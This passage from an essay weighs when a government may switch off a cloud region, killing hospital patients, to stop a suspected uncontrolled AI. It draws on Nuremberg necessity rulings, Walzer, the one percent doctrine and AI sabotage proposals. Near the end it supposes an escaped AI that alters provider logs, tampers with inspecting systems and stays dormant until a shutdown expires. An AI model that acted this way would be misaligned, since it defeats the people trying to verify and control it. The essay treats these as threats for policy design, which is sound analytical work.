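Taken literally, the first step is fanaticism, and a government that counts only people now alive doesn't have to accept it. But the break-even formula still permits many deaths. Rearranged, it shows that a shutdown could cause up to (*p*·*e* − *r*)·*M* deaths without killing more people than it saves in expectation. The table uses the earlier values of *e* and *M* and sets *r* to zero.

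| Probability of catastrophe | Deaths permitted, 10,000-death case | Deaths permitted, extinction case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 8 million |
| 10% | 500 | 80 million |
| Certain | 5,000 | 800 million |

In the 10,000-death case, the formula sets a meaningful limit, because even a certain disaster would justify no more than 5,000 deaths. In the extinction case, a 1% probability would justify 8 million deaths, so no hospital outage in one region could exceed the limit. Setting *r* at 1 in 100,000 takes 80,000 off each figure in the last column, which reduces the first to zero but barely changes the others.

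Nobody can measure *M* either, so an official who wants a shutdown may achieve more by describing the threat as extinction than by finding better evidence. The second step of the argument is only partly right, because officials might be able to tell from the provider's logs whether the AI is in the region, but not what it would do next.

### Kriegsräson at Nuremberg

Before the First World War, some German military writers argued that military necessity overrides the laws of war, a doctrine called *Kriegsräson*. During the war, Germany stripped factories in occupied Belgium and northern France and shipped the machinery home. It claimed military necessity on the grounds that the Allied blockade threatened its existence. *United States v Krupp* (1948), a Nuremberg judgment against the arms maker Alfried Krupp and his colleagues, quotes a legal scholar's reply to this claim. The rules let an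 army take or destroy private property only when its operations in the occupied territory made that imperative, and Germany had instead relied on a threat to its national survival.

German commanders made a similar plea after the Second World War. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the judgment on Wilhelm List, who commanded the occupation of Yugoslavia and Greece. List had too few troops to deal with the resistance, but his superiors refused to send more and demanded terror instead. Forces under his command killed thousands of innocent people in reprisal for the acts of unknown resistance fighters. The US tribunal observed that the defendants thought they could decide what was necessary and that necessity excused everything. It convicted List, ruling that commanders must obey international law "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even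 a war". If lawful measures failed, he could have limited his operations or withdrawn.

Krupp's lawyers argued that an emergency in the German war economy justified plundering occupied countries. The judges replied that the people who drafted the rules of war knew that one side always loses, and wrote them for desperate situations. The rules, they said, "comprise the law for such emergency". If any belligerent could set the rules aside whenever it thought its position critical, there would be no rules left. Critics fear very nearly the same thing from a government that declares an AI emergency.

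But the tribunals allowed for honest mistakes. In 1944, General Lothar Rendulic retreated through the Norwegian province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, roads, bridges and ports because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not follow in the strength he expected. The judges in the Hostages Trial acquitted him of this charge even though, in retrospect, the danger "did not actually exist". The rule on enemy property contained its own exception for urgent necessity, and Rendulic could honestly have concluded that it applied. The judges also found no evidence that the evacuation of the population had directly killed anyone.

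The tribunal applied a rule that contained an exception when it excused destruction of property caused by a false alarm, but it did not excuse the deliberate killing of civilians. A shutdown falls between the two, because the government would disable machines, foreseeing that patients would die. The tribunal accepted that war makes some incidental deaths unavoidable. Its judgment therefore leaves room for weighing collateral harm, as long as the rules provided for it before the emergency.

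A strict rule also protects only the people it covers. The same judgment allowed an army to shoot hostages as a last resort, because the customs of the time permitted it. The Geneva Conventions prohibited hostage-taking the following year.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer held that armies may never deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", an exception he tried to keep very small. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, sets out Walzer's two conditions. The danger must be imminent, meaning that it is present and real and leaves no other means of defence. It must also be of an "unusual and horrifying kind", such as large-scale massacre, so fear of losing an ordinary war is not enough.

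Walzer's example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought it was justified from 1940, when a Nazi victory seemed close, until 1942, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both in the war. He still considered the bombing a moral tragedy, and he approved of Britain's refusal to honour the head of its bomber force afterwards.

These conditions would rule out a shutdown after a single alarm. An 8.3% chance that the AI is in the region is not a present and real danger, however horrifying extinction would be. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's exemption as "tightly cabined".

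Bellamy doubts that the exception would stay so narrow, since almost any leader can make a plausible case for an emergency. Serbs in the 1990s could have argued that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to massacre and expulsion. He doesn't find that argument convincing, but he thinks Walzer's wording leaves room for it. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a country's enemies could use the exception too. In the cloud-region case, a host state that took the shutdown for the start of an attack could declare its own supreme emergency and retaliate.

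Bellamy also raises a historical objection with a practical lesson for anyone planning a shutdown. He argues that the air force itself had largely created Britain's choice in 1940 between bombing cities and doing nothing. For two decades its leaders, above all Hugh Trenchard, had favoured attacks on industrial centres and civilian morale. Another officer, John Slessor, had proposed attacking the enemy army's supply lines and headquarters instead, which American aircraft later did to great effect before D-Day. If Slessor's views had prevailed, Britain would have had more options. Bellamy also considers the bombing of cities ineffective, since German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944.

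A government that builds only a switch for whole regions could put itself in the same position. When the alarm came, officials could truthfully say they had no alternative, because nobody had paid for tools to suspend individual accounts.

Bellamy rejects Walzer's exception. His own rule forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but it might not protect the patients. In a supreme emergency, he would still let leaders take greater risks with civilian lives, provided any deaths are foreseen side effects of attacks on military targets. A government that disabled a region would not intend any patient to die. Walzer is stricter about such side effects and requires leaders to actively try to protect civilians, even if this puts their own soldiers at risk. For a shutdown, that would probably mean warning the hospitals even at some risk of alerting the AI.

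*The supreme emergency of war* (2014) goes further and argues that, if supreme emergencies exist, only they should justify going to war. Wars kill innocent people even when nobody aims at them, so by this reasoning a government could not excuse the patients' deaths just by saying it had foreseen but not intended them.

Walzer was also writing about the enemy's civilians. His exception is harder to extend to the patients in the cloud region, whose country has attacked nobody.

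### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, the CIA briefed US Vice-President Dick Cheney on a meeting in Afghanistan between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reads the scene from his book of the same name. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. He added that the issue was not analysis or the weight of the evidence.

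Treating a small chance as a certainty gives different answers from expected-value reasoning. Suppose *p* is 1% in the 10,000-death case. A shutdown would then avert 50 expected deaths and cause 200, so the government should leave the region running. If officials treat the 1% as a certainty, they will expect the shutdown to avert 5,000 deaths and will disable the region. Expected-value reasoning could still justify expensive precautions against a 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a city, because 1% of such a toll is a large number of deaths.

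Officials also can't apply Cheney's rule consistently. If there is a 1% chance that the shutdown starts a war, they have to treat the war as certain too. *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Washington Monthly's review of Suskind's book, points out that the US government did not treat every 1% threat as certain. Leaders chose which threats to treat that way, and the rule gave them no guidance on that choice. Commonweal's review argues that a government's power becomes almost limitless once mere suspicion is enough for it to act.

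In Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind says this way of thinking shaped later US decisions, including those on Iraq. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, largely over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found. One remark at a briefing can't explain a war, and the quotation depends on Suskind's reporting, but the war shows how much harm can follow when a government acts on a threat it hasn't verified.

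### Airstrikes and sabotage against AI projects

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023, is the AI proposal that critics cite most often. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about Pascal's mugging 16 years earlier, called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would agree to limit computing power and track the chips. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he argued, member states should fear a war less than a breach of the halt, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

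Yudkowsky proposed that states enforce an international agreement, and he later said he had not meant that they should use nuclear weapons first. But in a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter objected that his wording went well beyond an enforceable treaty because it covered countries that had never signed. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause.

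Vice's complaint is about *r*, and whether it succeeds depends on *p*. Yudkowsky thinks that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone, so even a substantial risk of war could be the smaller danger in his view. His conclusion doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 1% could accept all of his reasoning about stakes and still oppose the airstrike. The proposal is more worrying if governments adopt his conclusion without sharing his estimate.

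In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, and that this threat can deter everyone from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The measures they describe escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical strikes, and finally broader hostilities.

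They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. To limit the damage, they propose that states explain the escalation ladder to each other to prevent misunderstandings, build large AI data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can spare centres that only run consumer services.

Building data centres in remote places would protect the people who live near them, but not a patient in a distant city whose records are on the servers. Inspections would help more, as long as the dangerous project and the hospital records were not in the same building.

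The trigger for an attack also depends on a rival's opinion. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect to lose its project if any rival believes the risk is unacceptable. They argue that a state's powerful AI threatens its rivals' survival whether or not the state keeps control of it. A developer therefore could not remove the reason for an attack by showing that its AI was under control.

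They mention two earlier cases of such thinking. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China never used nuclear weapons in war. This doesn't prove that the danger was small, but a leader who had treated it as certain would have started a war to prevent a nuclear attack that didn't happen.

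Other critics worry more about who decides. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, uses the term "stomp reflex" for governments' tendency to seize and abuse emergency powers in a crisis. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars had too much influence over the study of existential risk, and that decisions about such risks should be more democratic.

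In the cloud-region case, their objection applies to the formula's inputs. A few advisers would choose *p*, decide whether future generations count towards *M*, and guess how many patients would die. Nobody can hold a vote within hours, so the public could only have a say earlier, when a legislature sets the rules. Even then, the patients abroad would have no vote.

### Why the size of the threat still has to count

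Suppose investigators have confirmed that the AI is in the region, that it is about to release a pathogen that will kill everyone, and that switching off the region will stop it. A rule against causing 200 deaths, whatever the stakes, would forbid the shutdown, and the 200 patients would die anyway, along with everyone else.

Bellamy admits it is very hard to argue that Churchill should have risked defeat to keep his conscience clean. He cites Augustine's view that failing to protect innocent people from grave injustice, when you could have, is as bad as committing the injustice. The philosopher Brian Orend describes an absolute ban on attacking civilians as letting justice be done "though the heavens fall", and calls such a ban unrealistic and unreasonable.

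Moral theories that forbid harming the innocent can still allow it in such cases. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would lead to a better result. Threshold deontologists make an exception when the consequences of refusing are terrible enough. Walzer holds a view of this kind. Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just-war theorists treat the protection of civilians as absolute, while others allow exceptions only in extreme circumstances.

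A common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why the ban should apply when 19,999 lives are at stake but not when 20,000 are. Speed limits and the age of adulthood are arbitrary in the same way, so this is a weak reason to have no threshold. It is harder to decide how the threshold should work when the catastrophe is uncertain.

Suppose a government may cause one death only if it expects to prevent at least 100. A shutdown that causes 200 deaths must then avert 20,000 expected deaths, which is impossible in the 10,000-death case. In the extinction case, with *r* at zero, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 40,000. That is much stricter, but a large enough *M* still satisfies the rule. A threshold deontologist who wants to prevent this must also require that the evidence make the catastrophe likely before its size can override the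 ban. The pathogen example would meet that requirement, but a 1 in 40,000 suspicion would not.

### Testing limits on the cloud-region case

A government could set a minimum standard of evidence that stays the same however large the threat. Gruetzemacher, for example, demands extremely high confidence before his most drastic class of measures. For a cloud region, the standard could be that the AI is more likely than not to be there. One alarm, which puts the probability at 8.3%, would not meet that standard, but two independent alarms, which put it at 89%, would. Officials could no longer make up for weak evidence by describing a worse catastrophe, and a forger would have to trigger both alarms.

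This rule does the most harm when waiting would make the shutdown useless. Suppose 1 in 100 uncontrolled AIs would cause extinction, and *r* is 1 in 100,000. After one alarm, an immediate shutdown would save about 580,000 lives in expectation, and the rule would forbid it. Its supporters can reply that nobody knows whether the 1 in 100 is right, and that the rule should guard against guesses like this. But if the guess is correct, the rule is a terrible mistake.

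The standard also covers only whether the AI is present. Officials could hardly ever act if they had to show that extinction was more likely than not, but without that requirement they can still say whatever they like about what the AI would do.

Counting the shutdown's own catastrophic risks makes it less useful to exaggerate *M*, because a larger *M* then raises the expected harm of shutting the AI down as well as of leaving it running. A government should compare the risk the shutdown adds, *r*, with the risk it removes, instead of setting a fixed maximum for *r*. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. That limit would rule out a shutdown with *r* at 1 in 100,000. This seems sensible if the AI is probably harmless, but if *p* is 1% and the shutdown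 removes a tenth of it, the shutdown removes 100 times as much risk as it adds.

Even this comparison gives the patients little protection if the host state agrees to the shutdown. The risk of war then almost disappears, and if the shutdown carries no other extinction risk, the threshold falls back to 1 in 4 million.

A ceiling on collateral harm would protect patients more directly. If officials could not order a shutdown they expected to kill more than 1,000 people, they could still disable a region, since the earlier range for that was 5 to 900 deaths. They could not black out a country's hospitals, or argue that the threat of extinction makes 8 million deaths acceptable.

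The ceiling would forbid an operation expected to kill 1,001 people, even if that operation would stop a proven threat of extinction. A legislature could keep the power to raise the ceiling, but leaders would then invoke extinction to persuade legislators. Officials could also get round the ceiling by dividing one operation into several orders. Separate orders for ten regions, with 200 deaths in each, would cause 2,000 deaths, so the ceiling would have to apply to the running total. Officials might also treat the ceiling as an allowance and stop looking for ways to save patients once their estimate fell below 1,000 deaths.

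Independent verification addresses the complaint in the Krupp judgment about a belligerent that acts at its own "sole discretion". Someone who did not raise the alarm and won't give the order would check the evidence before anyone acts. This would make it much harder for a leader to act on a private suspicion, as Cheney's rule allowed. The verifiers would need someone on duty at all hours and immediate access to the provider's logs, and they should include someone from the host state if possible.

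Verification fails if it takes longer than the AI needs to spread, or if the verifiers rely on logs the AI has altered. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect data centres without revealing their owners' secrets. That might work between rival states, but an inspector looking for an uncontrolled AI could be a copy of the same model, or a system the AI had already tampered with. Verifiers also can't measure the probability of extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters', so any estimate would depend largely on who was on the panel.

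A time limit with review would prevent an emergency from continuing by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that Walzer gives no exact date for the end of Britain's supreme emergency. Britain kept bombing German cities until 1945, years after he thinks it stopped being justified. An order that expires after 72 hours would guard against this better if an outside body, rather than the officials who gave the order, decided whether to renew it.

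The time limit does not protect patients who die in the first three days. An AI with information about the limit might also stay inactive until the region came back online. Reviewers who require proof that the AI is still there may restore service while it is present but undetected, and if they instead require proof that it has gone, they may never restore service. They may also renew every order automatically because they fear being blamed for a catastrophe.

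Someone also has to enforce these limits. The Nuremberg tribunals could try List and Krupp because Germany had lost the war, and no court would have the same power over a strong state that had disabled a region abroad. Where a court or parliamentary inquiry does have authority over officials who acted on a false alarm, Rendulic's acquittal suggests it would be fair to ask whether they reached an honest conclusion from what they knew at the time. Before they switch off the region, officials should therefore have to write down their evidence, their estimates of *p* and *r*, and the number of deaths they expect.
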